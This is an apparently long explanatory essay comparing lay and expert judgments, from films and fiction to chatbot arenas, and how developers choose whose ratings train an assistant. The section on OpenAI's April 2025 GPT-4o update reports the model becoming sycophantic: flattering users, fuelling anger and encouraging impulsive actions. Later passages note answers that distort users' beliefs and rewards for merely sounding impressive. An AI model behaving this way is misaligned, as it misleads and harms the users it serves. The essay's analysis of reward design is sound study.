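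Experts did better in a study of architects. Vartanian and colleagues (2017) used creativity ratings of 40 American architects, collected between 1957 and 1961 from journal editors, other experts and the architects themselves. The ratings predicted how popular the architects' works were about half a century later, when the American Institute of Architects surveyed its members and the public. But highly regarded architects probably also got the most prominent commissions, and people can't vote for buildings they don't know about.

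An early verdict can therefore help to create the reputation that later seems to confirm it. This is especially worrying when the verdict depends partly on luck. In the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Belgium, the organisers draw the order of performance at random. Ginsburgh reports that pianists who play on the first evening, or first on any evening, are less likely to finish near the top. Finalists who placed higher went on to have more recordings in catalogues and better ratings from critics, so the draw may have helped some of their careers.

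### Predicting the National Film Registry

The US National Film Registry offers a larger test of lasting importance. Each year the Library of Congress adds 25 films that are at least ten years old and that it considers "culturally, historically, or aesthetically significant", according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The National Film Registry Announces Its Latest Inductees* (2026). *Cross-evaluation of metrics to estimate the significance of creative works* (Wasserman, Zeng and Amaral, 2015) examined how well different measures identify Registry films in a network of 15,425 American films.

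One measure was citations, which IMDb users record when a later film refers to an earlier one, for example by imitating a scene. The researchers also separately counted "long-gap" citations, which come from films released at least 25 years later.

The last column below can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen Registry film scores higher than a randomly chosen film outside the Registry. Guessing would give 0.50.

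| Measure | Films with data | Chance of ranking the Registry film higher |
|---|---|---|
| Metascore | 13% | 0.93 |
| IMDb average rating | 96% | 0.88 |
| Long-gap citations | 100% | 0.88 |
| Roger Ebert's star rating | 24% | 0.87 |
| Total citations | 100% | 0.86 |
| Number of IMDb votes | 96% | 0.76 |

Critics seem to do better than the crowd, but the rows cover different films. Wasserman and colleagues warn that fewer than 15% of films from before 1995 have a Metascore, and that the ones that do are more likely to be classics that returned to cinemas. In a separate analysis of 766 films with complete data, the Metascore was only slightly more useful than the IMDb rating, and the difference was within the margin of error. Both were far more useful than Ebert's stars. The study is therefore good evidence for asking many critics instead of one, but only weak evidence for preferring critics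 to the crowd.

Comparing ratings with the National Film Registry doesn't test early verdicts, because IMDb users rated *Casablanca* decades after it became a classic, and many reviews of old films date from a re-release. Experts also help choose the films in the Registry, so a follower of Bourdieu could say that critics predict its selections because critics and those experts learned the same canon.

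Citations depend less on critics' opinions. *Willy Wonka & the Chocolate Factory* disappointed at the box office in 1971 and received no citations in its first four years, but later collected 52 long-gap citations. It wasn't in the Registry when Wasserman and colleagues submitted their paper, but the Library added it six months later, according to VOA News. In another study of film citations, *Measuring Long-Term Impact Based on Network Centrality*, most of the films that ranked as milestones had won no awards when they came out. All but one had an above-average IMDb rating.

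But film-makers don't only cite films they admire. Among the citations of *The Seven Year Itch* that came with a description, 55% referred to the scene in which Marilyn Monroe's dress blows up over a subway grating. Those citations are evidence that the scene is famous, but they are little evidence about the rest of the film.

Experts' early verdicts give some indication of which works will last. Juries seem better at choosing a good shortlist than at picking the best book on it, so a reader has little reason to prefer the Booker winner to the other shortlisted novels.

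### Finding the cause of a gap

Someone comparing a crowd score with a critic score can often explain the gap without deciding who has better taste. Each check below tests one explanation, and several may apply at once. If a gap remains after the first four checks, the two groups probably value different things.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Collect more ratings from the same kinds of raters, and calculate the corrected correlation | The gap shrinks, or the corrected correlation is close to 1 |
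| Different raters | Have the same people rate all the items, or compare raters' past ratings | The gap shrinks when the raters are the same or have similar histories |
| Different time horizon | Have both groups rate the item at the same age, then again years later | The gap shrinks when the dates match |
| Outside cues | Hide the name, price and reputation from both groups | The gap shrinks in the blind ratings |
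| Different criteria | Ask every rater separately about enjoyment and excellence | The groups agree more on each question than on a single overall score |

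## Where lay and expert raters of AI output disagree

Several of these checks are easier to run on AI output than on wine or films. Researchers can show lay and expert raters the same texts, hide who or what wrote them, and ask both groups the same question. Reputation, timing and the choice of items then can't explain a difference between the groups' ratings. In one large experiment of this kind, lay readers and trained writers still disagreed about which passages of fiction were better written.

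### Fiction in the style of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI passages of up to 450 words that imitated 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The human passages came from 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes. The researchers first gave three chatbots the same instructions as the writers, including 20 sample excerpts from each author. They then fine-tuned (further trained) one of the chatbots, GPT-4o, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

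The same 28 writers were the expert raters, though none of them judged their own work. The lay raters were 516 people with college degrees, recruited through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Each rater saw a human passage beside an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they chose the one closer to the original author's style. The two groups made 10,920 choices in all.

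Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Suppose that readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time. The odds that it wins are 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33, and the odds that the human passage wins are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. The paper's ratio divides one by the other, which gives about 5.4, the square of the simple odds. The win rate is therefore

√ratio / (1 + √ratio)

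The lay readers' ratio for the quality of the fine-tuned passages was 5.42. Its square root is 2.33, and 2.33 / (1 + 2.33) is 70%. The table converts all the ratios this way. Kappa measures agreement within a group, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Question and type of AI passage | Experts chose AI | Lay readers chose AI | Experts' kappa | Lay readers' kappa |
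|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Style, prompted | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The experts chose the human passage 73% of the time, or less than three to one. But Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' ratio of 0.13 for the quality of prompted passages as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing.

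Noise can't explain the gap between lay and expert judgments of quality. A reader who chooses at random picks the AI passage half the time, so lay readers who shared the experts' taste but judged carelessly would choose prompted AI between 27% and 50% of the time. They chose it 57% of the time. The style result is harder to interpret, because lay readers chose prompted AI 51% of the time, which could mean that they found the imitations equally good or that many of them couldn't tell which was closer to the original.

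Lay readers agreed little with one another. For prompted AI, their kappa of 0.08 means that two lay readers chose the same passage about 55% of the time, compared with roughly 75% for two experts. But each pair of prompted passages had 19 lay raters and only three experts. If we treat kappa as the average correlation between two raters, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.62 for the 19 lay readers together and 0.68 for the three experts, so the combined lay verdict is nearly as repeatable as the experts'.

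These kappas don't show whether the two groups would rank the passages the same way. Both groups might like the same AI passages best, with lay readers more favourable to AI throughout. A corrected correlation would settle this, but it requires the agreement between an expert and a lay reader who judged the same pair. Chakrabarty and colleagues report agreement only within each group, but others could calculate agreement between the groups from the individual choices they published.

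The experts were also unusual judges, because they came from a small number of programmes, where they may have learned the same habits, and were rating their peers' writing against a machine's. Experts chose a prompted passage less often the more confidently a detection program identified it as AI-written, while lay readers did not mark such passages down. Three features of style, including the density of clichés, accounted for about a quarter of the link between detectability and the experts' preferences. The rest could come from flaws that the researchers did not measure, or from experts recognising a chatbot's style and voting against it.

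Fine-tuning removed most of these signs. The detector caught 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the experts' preference for human writing turned into a modest preference for AI writing. Some of that change may have other causes, because the prompted passages came from three chatbots imitating 50 authors and the fine-tuned ones from a single chatbot imitating 30.

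Chakrabarty and colleagues also pooled the lay and expert judgments and found that readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing for 28 of the 30 authors. Lay readers made 21 of every 24 of these judgments, so the pooled result mostly reflects their taste. Weighting the two groups equally might have changed the result for some authors.

The three chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are now old, so their win rates are a poor guide to how current models would do. The gap between the groups may also have changed, since fine-tuning alone shrank it from 30 points to 12. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite newer evidence about lay readers, a 2026 New York Times quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI's.

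### What the two groups of readers looked for

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a follow-up, used 131 lay judges and the same 28 writers. Its results are majority votes of three experts or five lay judges per pair. Experts preferred the human passage for quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and lay judges did in 44.0%. After the AI was fine-tuned, experts preferred its passage in 62.2% of pairs, and lay judges did in 68.9%.

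The experts' kappas match those in the earlier paper, so these results apparently reuse the same expert judgments rather than replicate them. The experts' preference for human writing rises from 73% to 82.7% because a majority vote discards the outvoted judge's choice. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between the groups after fine-tuning, whereas the earlier paper did. With only 90 pairs, a gap of 6.7 points could easily be chance, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the groups had come to agree.

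The reasons judges gave for their preferences are the more useful part of the follow-up. Lay judges tended to prefer writing that flowed well, was organised and was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay judges, and more often discussed the narrator's perspective, the imagery and how particular sentences worked. One lay judge, reading an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences, asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long".

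Experts and lay judges sometimes noticed the same feature and drew opposite conclusions. In one pair, an expert praised a passage for its idiosyncratic, conversational voice, while a lay judge found the conversational style hard to follow. Both were asked which passage was better written, but for the lay judge this was close to asking which was easier to read, so the groups were partly using different criteria.

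Lay and expert raters do not always differ. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them which passages were AI-written. One admitted to "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having chosen the easier passage over the more original one. Another had expected to be better at recognising AI writing. Experts evidently still rewarded fluent prose despite their training, at least when they had ten pairs to judge.

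### Judging empathy

Untrained raters may also reward different things from experts when they judge emotional support, which many people seek from chatbots. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines 200 text conversations in which someone responds to a personal problem. People wrote all the replies, so the study compares raters rather than chatbots, but developers who want a supportive assistant have to ask raters much the same questions.

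In a study by Kumar and colleagues, three communication experts and a larger number of crowd workers answered 21 questions, such as how far a reply validated the other person's emotions. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between two experts but 0.33 between the experts' median rating and the crowd's average. The paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of the values in its table is 0.33.

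The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. This gap lowers the weighted kappa even if both groups rank the replies in the same order. Suppose two sets of ratings each have a standard deviation of one point and correlate at 0.6. If their averages are equal, the weighted kappa is also 0.6, but if one set averages a point higher, the kappa falls to 0.4. The weighted kappa of 0.33 therefore probably understates how much the experts and the crowd agreed on which replies were better.

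Noise may have lowered agreement further, because most conversations had only one to four crowd ratings. If two crowd workers' ratings correlated at 0.2, for example, the average of three would have a reliability of 0.43, and reaching 0.80 would take 16 workers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that averaging did not close the gap with the experts, but they had too few ratings per conversation to test this properly.

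Noise and generosity clearly did not fully explain some disagreements. One person replied to someone in difficulty that "we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the problem as something everyone has. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. Experts generally agreed more about things they could point to in the text, such as questions and advice, than about whether a reply showed understanding.

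The experts are also an imperfect standard. All three co-wrote the paper, and one trained with another, so they may share habits as well as skill. For one set of conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated the replies. On six questions, their ratings had a median kappa of 0.33 with the crowd's and 0.11 with the experts'. If the aim is for people to feel understood, the crowd's ratings were the better guide.

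Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people seeking support may both have rated replies generously out of politeness, which would raise the kappa between them. This is plausible, and a correlation would help show whether the two groups also preferred the same replies. But someone can feel comforted by a reply that breaks the rules of good listening, and it isn't obvious that the expert's rating should then count for more.

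### How far experts agree with one another

In these two studies, the experts agreed with one another much more than lay raters did, but that isn't always true. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score research proposals written by an AI model. Four of the researchers scored each set of three proposals answering the same question.

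At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, slightly less often than two lay readers agreed about prompted fiction. One reason may be that the same model had written all three proposals in response to the same question, which left little difference in quality to detect. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's revised preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion:

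| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It helped only when researchers felt strongly confident afterwards, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs, and in many of them the two proposals answered different questions. Other researchers matched the first researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model in the paper, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

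The 77% is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher in the other pair and checked which was higher. For the 50 pairs of proposals where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe clear cases, so they don't measure how often safety researchers agree about proposals in general.

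If two researchers each picked the group's favourite 87% of the time and their errors were independent, they would agree in about 77% of cases (0.87² + 0.13²). So 77% agreement does not mean that experts are wrong 23% of the time.

Experts may also disagree with their own earlier scores, as the wine competition judges did. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, studied nine experts in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals generated from patents. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were unchanged, 37.5% were a point higher and 25% were a point lower. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

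Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reproduce each expert's scores. In one method, they edited the model using information about the expert's background. Adding the expert's own account of how they scored proposals made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't put all their judgment into words, and that criteria written down after the scoring may be partly rationalisations. The small model may also have made poor use of the extra text.

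The edited model matched 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match 10%, so the model's innovativeness scores must have been systematically too high or too low. Counting only exact matches gives the model no credit for such scores, even if it ranked the proposals in the same order as the expert.

Expert preferences are at least partly predictable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) describes reward models trained on scientists' ratings. Given two items, the biology model correctly predicted 69% of the time which one a scientist would rate as more novel, and the social science model 64%. The best of three leading general-purpose reward models was right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. General-purpose models may therefore miss what scientists value, although the specialised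 models had the advantage of training on ratings from the same task. Training a general-purpose model on lay people's ratings of the same items would show how much of the improvement came from expertise.

### Votes in chatbot arenas

The largest public source of lay opinion about chatbots is the arena, a website where anyone can compare two chatbots. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the best-known one, Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, receives answers from two models, and votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". The visitor sees the models' names only after voting, so a model's reputation can't sway the vote unless the visitor recognises its style.

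According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), the 2024 paper that introduced Chatbot Arena showed that the arena's votes agree with expert judgment. This is a good reason not to dismiss the votes as mere popularity. But lay voters and experts can agree on most answers and still differ when an answer is fluent but wrong, because lay voters may be unable to check the facts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites Wu and Aji's finding that a single arena-style score gives fluent style too much weight relative to factual correctness.

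Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, measured the influence of presentation in Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They analysed about 137,000 votes on 116 models. Their statistical model gives each chatbot its own strength and then estimates how the odds of winning change with the look and wording of an answer. These are simple odds, so an increase of 11% takes an even contest from 50% to 1.11 / 2.11, or 52.6%. The table shows the effect of a difference of one standard deviation between the two answers, with the other features held constant:

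| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Win rate in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headings | +6.8% | 51.6% |

Each effect is small, but they add up. An answer one standard deviation higher in bold text, length and variety of vocabulary would win about 58% of the time against an otherwise equal answer. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they had measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. The model gpt-oss-120b, which used a lot of formatting, fell 48 places. The overall order was similar, with a correlation of 0.93 between adjusted and unadjusted ratings, but many models' ratings are so close that a small change moves them many places.

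Removing the influence of length and headings can also remove real quality, because a longer answer may be more complete and headings can make a complicated answer easier to use. The adjusted ranking is therefore not a reliable guide to what experts would have said. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside tests of ability and found no evidence that the adjusted one measured ability better. They recommend publishing the two side by side.

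How much presentation matters probably depends on the task. *SocialArena* (2026) tests chatbots' social skills through role-play. Its annotators follow detailed criteria and have to justify every choice, and they preferred the longer answer only 51% of the time. Having to give reasons may have reduced the influence of length, but the answers were also short, and the median difference between winner and loser was three tokens (words or parts of words). Lay readers of the fiction passages also had to justify their choices, and they still disagreed with the experts.

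Some arenas are open only to experts. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 active researchers on AI-generated research proposals, without telling them which system wrote each one. Fourteen AI judges matched the researchers' overall preferences between 60% and 73% of the time. The arena had no lay voters, and Compar:IA does not separate out experts, so neither can show whether the public and specialists would rank the same models differently. If specialists voted on a sample of the French answers, Zilinskas and colleagues' method could show whether bold text and length influence them less.

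### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it had to decide whether to follow users, who liked the update, or experts, who had doubts about it. It released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

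OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the episode does not isolate the effect of training on user approval.

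Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, staff who had experience designing the model's behaviour and knew the company's guidelines well, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of users' positive response, and later described this as "the wrong call".

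OpenAI says, however, that none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The testers' doubts were justified but vague, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed them.

OpenAI says in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier and shorter account, that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and did not fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who is angry with a friend may give a thumbs-up to an answer that takes the user's side, then regret acting on it a week later. Users and testers may therefore have disagreed partly because they judged answers over different time horizons, as with young Bordeaux. If OpenAI had asked the same users again a month later, their ratings might have been closer to the testers' view.

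One case can't show how often expert testers are right when users disagree. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and in its accounts it doesn't say whether testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. People are more likely to remember a vague warning if a public failure follows it.

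## How to choose whose approval trains an assistant

With GPT-4o, OpenAI had to weigh users' approval against its testers' doubts just before a release. A developer can make this easier by deciding earlier whose approval to use for which kind of answer:

1. Decide what the answer is for: pleasure, correctness or later benefit.
2. Test whether lay raters can see the difference that matters.
3. Have lay and expert raters rate the same answers.
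4. Calculate agreement within each group and between the groups.
5. Find the kinds of prompt on which the groups disagree.
6. Choose the raters for each kind of prompt.

### What an answer is for

A limerick is for pleasure, so the person who asked for it is the best judge of whether it was funny. A question about a drug dose has a correct answer, which a pharmacist is more likely than the user to recognise. Advice about leaving a job is supposed to help later, so neither the user nor an expert can be sure at the time that it will.

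Many answers have several purposes, such as a message that explains a diagnosis and comforts the patient. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) recommends collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, since even "helpfulness" combines correctness, coherence, complexity and length. The developer then has to decide how much each quality counts, a decision that a single overall rating leaves to each rater.

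Asking users what they value is a poor substitute for examining how they rate answers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from an AI with how they rated 29,347 answers. In the survey, they ranked helpfulness and factual accuracy as most important, at nearly 90 out of 100. But features the survey left out, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it included. Those measures were crude, and people who prioritised a quality did favour models that others thought had it. Even so, a developer who relied on the survey would not have known that longer answers also tended to get higher ratings.

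### Whether lay raters can see the difference

A developer can take good answers, plant a known error such as a wrong dose in a copy of each, and ask lay raters which version is better. If the raters prefer the flawed copy half the time, they probably can't see the error, and hiring more of them won't help. If they find it once they know what to look for, better instructions may be enough.

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay raters could recognise particular behaviours in emotional support. GPT-5.6 replied to Reddit posts in three styles: its default, as a friend and as a therapist. As a friend, it more often endorsed the poster's view of events, for example by agreeing that someone else was to blame. Lay raters, 94 in all and about three per reply, used a checklist that covered such endorsements. Their majority vote caught 18 of the 30 endorsements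 that two clinically trained raters had both identified. The lay raters found the three styles about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4, so training on those ratings would do little to discourage endorsement.

Lay people may still be able to recognise endorsement. One lay rating of it had a reliability of only 0.08, so the average of three has a reliability of about 0.21, and a larger group might have caught more. The trained raters found it difficult too. Their weighted kappa with each other was 0.40, and the kappa between their average and the lay average was 0.41. Endorsement can also be appropriate if the writer really was treated badly.

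### Rating a shared set

Both groups should answer the same questions about the same replies, without knowing which model wrote them. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) usefully separates pleasure from later benefit. Participants ranked six replies both by what the person asking for advice would most want to receive right now and by what was most likely to help in the longer run. The long-run ranking is still a forecast, like a critic's score for a young Bordeaux, so it needs checking against what happens later.

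Experts and users should also see the answers displayed in the same way. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged the same answers more harshly when the text appeared all at once than when it appeared gradually. If experts read saved transcripts while users vote in the live product, the developer could mistake this effect for a difference in taste.

Some raters should judge the same answers twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If their errors were independent, each choice matched the person's lasting preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is tiny, but the method is valuable because raters who are consistent with themselves and still disagree with one another probably have different tastes.

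For each kind of prompt, the developer can then calculate the average correlations within and between the groups, and use them to calculate the corrected correlation. An overall correlation of 0.8 could combine near-perfect agreement about code with almost none about relationship advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, found that the assistant risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% about health, but under 1% about software. These figures don't measure disagreement between lay and expert raters, but they suggest checking relationships, lifestyle and health, where users may well approve of answers that an expert would mark down. About 40% of the conversations concerned software, so a developer should sample each topic separately to get enough prompts about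 the others.

Where the groups disagree, the developer should check for noise, different timing and different criteria before concluding that they want different things.

### How many lay ratings replace an expert

Suppose that the prompts are medical questions and the target is the expert consensus. If one expert's rating has a reliability of 0.5, it correlates with that consensus at √0.5, or 0.71. The average of several lay ratings correlates with it at

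corrected correlation × √(reliability of the lay average)

The reliability of an average lay rating can't exceed 1. If the lay and expert consensuses correlate at 0.6, the average of even a million lay ratings can't correlate with the expert consensus above 0.6, and one expert is a better guide to that consensus.

If the two consensuses correlate at 0.9, enough lay ratings can match the expert. Their average needs a reliability of 0.5 / 0.9², or about 0.62. If one lay rating has a reliability of 0.1, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.61 for 14 ratings and 0.625 for 15, so it takes 15. Matching a panel of experts is much harder:

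| Experts | Correlation of their average with the expert consensus | Lay ratings needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 113 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 720 |
| 5 | 0.91 | No number is enough |

If an expert rating costs twenty times as much as a lay rating, 15 lay ratings cost less than one expert rating, but 42 lay ratings cost slightly more than two expert ratings.

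The table assumes that everyone rates the same answer. Developers often collect one rating on each of many answers instead. Training a reward model on all these ratings averages out much of the noise, so noisy lay ratings are less of a problem than the table suggests. But the reward model still learns the lay consensus, so the limit of 0.6 or 0.9 remains.

### When users' enjoyment is the target

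Now suppose that the prompts ask for jokes and the target is what lay people enjoy. One lay rating correlates with the lay consensus at √0.1, or 0.32. One expert's rating correlates with it at 0.42 if the two consensuses correlate at 0.6, and at 0.64 if they correlate at 0.9. As with Bordeaux, a single expert therefore predicts lay people's enjoyment better than a single lay rater does, but it doesn't take many lay ratings to reverse this:

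| Lay ratings needed to match | If the consensuses correlate at 0.6 | If they correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 7 |
| Any number of experts | 6 | 39 |

For jokes, paying for experts makes little sense unless lay ratings are unusually hard to get. But as with books, even a perfect lay average would poorly predict what one user will enjoy. If lasting differences in taste cause much of the disagreement among lay raters, the developer may need that user's own ratings.

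### How to screen for expertise

These calculations assume that the developer has found real experts, but people's own descriptions of their skills may not identify experts. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, one specific person or an unspecified person. Crowdworkers who listed skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who didn't. Hartmann suspects that the label was too vague for people to realize it meant linguistics.

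Hartmann recruited seven local students for their results in linguistics classes. They were right 80.8% of the time, although nearly all the available students spoke English as a second language. The difference between their accuracy and the crowdworkers' was not statistically significant, and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on how people describe themselves than for choosing them by their grades.

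Testing candidates on questions with known answers is a more direct way to screen them. Hartmann dropped people who did worse than chance on questions that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest, whose accuracy averaged 78.5%. That figure is probably too high, because Hartmann used the same answers to select people and to measure their accuracy. A developer can avoid this by selecting candidates with one set of questions and measuring their accuracy on another. A majority vote of the students and self-described experts reached 86.2% without this selection, and the AI model Kimi K3 reached 94.5%, so screening individuals may not be the best way to improve accuracy.

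A developer can't check candidates' ratings of poems against correct answers. It's safer to check their training and experience, and whether they give similar ratings when they see the same poem again, than to keep only those who agree with the existing experts. Selecting for agreement would produce high agreement, but possibly also a narrow taste.

### The options and their current use

| Source of approval | For | Against |
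|---|---|---|
| Users' votes | Cheap, and about users' own requests | Few users vote, usually before they know how things turned out |
| Paid lay raters | The developer controls who rates and what they judge | They often rate answers to other people's requests and may miss errors |
| Experts | They can spot errors that others miss | They are scarce and expensive, and may share a narrow taste |
| Expert-written criteria | One set can grade many answers | They omit what experts can't put into words |
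| Delayed ratings | They can capture regret and later benefit | They are slow, and many users won't reply |
| A mixture by task | Each purpose gets suitable raters | Someone has to sort the prompts and set the weights |
| Models fitted to each user | They can serve unusual tastes | They need many ratings from each person |

Meta has trained a chatbot on its users' heart reactions, which they gave to about one message in a thousand (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). The reward model predicted these hearts well, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. Meta then trained a new version with weights of 0.3 on hearts, 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Users gave it 28% more hearts than a version trained without them, or about one extra heart in 3,600 messages. According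 to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety held up, but both scores fell in its results.

Paid lay raters are a better choice when the developer wants to ask a specific question. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose between answers that differed in how they used an assistant's memory of the user. The instructions didn't imply that more personal answers were better. After excluding incomplete and careless work, the researchers kept 821 of 972 judgments. For other tasks, new lay ratings may add little. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), existing reward models and automatic measures often outperform non-expert raters, but people with the expertise to judge long answers are hard to hire.

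Meta trained its helpfulness and safety reward models on the judgments of people it calls expert annotators. They were experts in applying guidelines, not in subjects such as medicine or law. Other researchers trained reward models on scientists' ratings of novelty, which is a closer example of using subject expertise.

Expert-written criteria let developers grade more answers than the experts could review themselves. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. OpenAI turns their feedback into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading other answers, such as whether an answer recognises an emergency. OpenAI says it uses the rubrics to measure progress, but doesn't say that it uses them as a training reward. A developer could use rubrics as a reward, but a long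 list can encourage answers that cover every item and make the one that matters to the patient hard to find.

Delayed ratings are the most promising option for advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on ratings from the end of the conversation and another on ratings that also took the outcome into account. They then had 200 people shop with one or the other. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met their requirements, such as an 8K screen:

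| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one was much more useful. But a language model played the raters and simulated the outcomes during training, and it is much clearer whether a screen is 8K than how advice about a marriage turned out.

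People also have to notice that something went wrong. In a sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, *Who's in Charge?* found above-average approval when Claude's answers risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways they often regretted, such as sending a message it had drafted, but above average when they had come to believe something false. Delayed ratings may therefore reveal a bad message to an ex-partner more easily than a conspiracy theory the user still believes.

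Meta's project also used a mixture by task, with three reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts, each with its own set of prompts. Mixing by task is probably the best general approach, because no single group is the right judge of both a limerick and a drug dose. A developer might use lay ratings for limericks, physicians' criteria for drug doses and delayed ratings for career advice.

Models fitted to each user have been disappointing so far. When Chen and colleagues predicted which answers people would choose, personal information improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of everyone's preferences improved it by 1.11. The typical participant had only six conversations, so more data might help. Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, a 2026 study that found only marginal gains from training on individuals' preferences. *Tailored to you* (2026), which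 followed users over several sessions, found that personalising a chatbot had no detectable effect on their regret or on how competent they thought it was. Specific requests may be more useful than general profiles, since people who asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in their ratings.

### Answers that merely impress

Training towards any group's approval also rewards whatever impresses that group. Suppose an answer's rating depends equally on its quality and on how impressive it sounds, and the two are unrelated. If a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the highest-rated one, its quality and impressiveness will each be about 1.8 standard deviations above average. If nearly all the answers are already correct, quality has little room to improve, and most of the gain in rating will come from sounding impressive. Adding more raters from the same group won't solve this,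 because the same things impress them.

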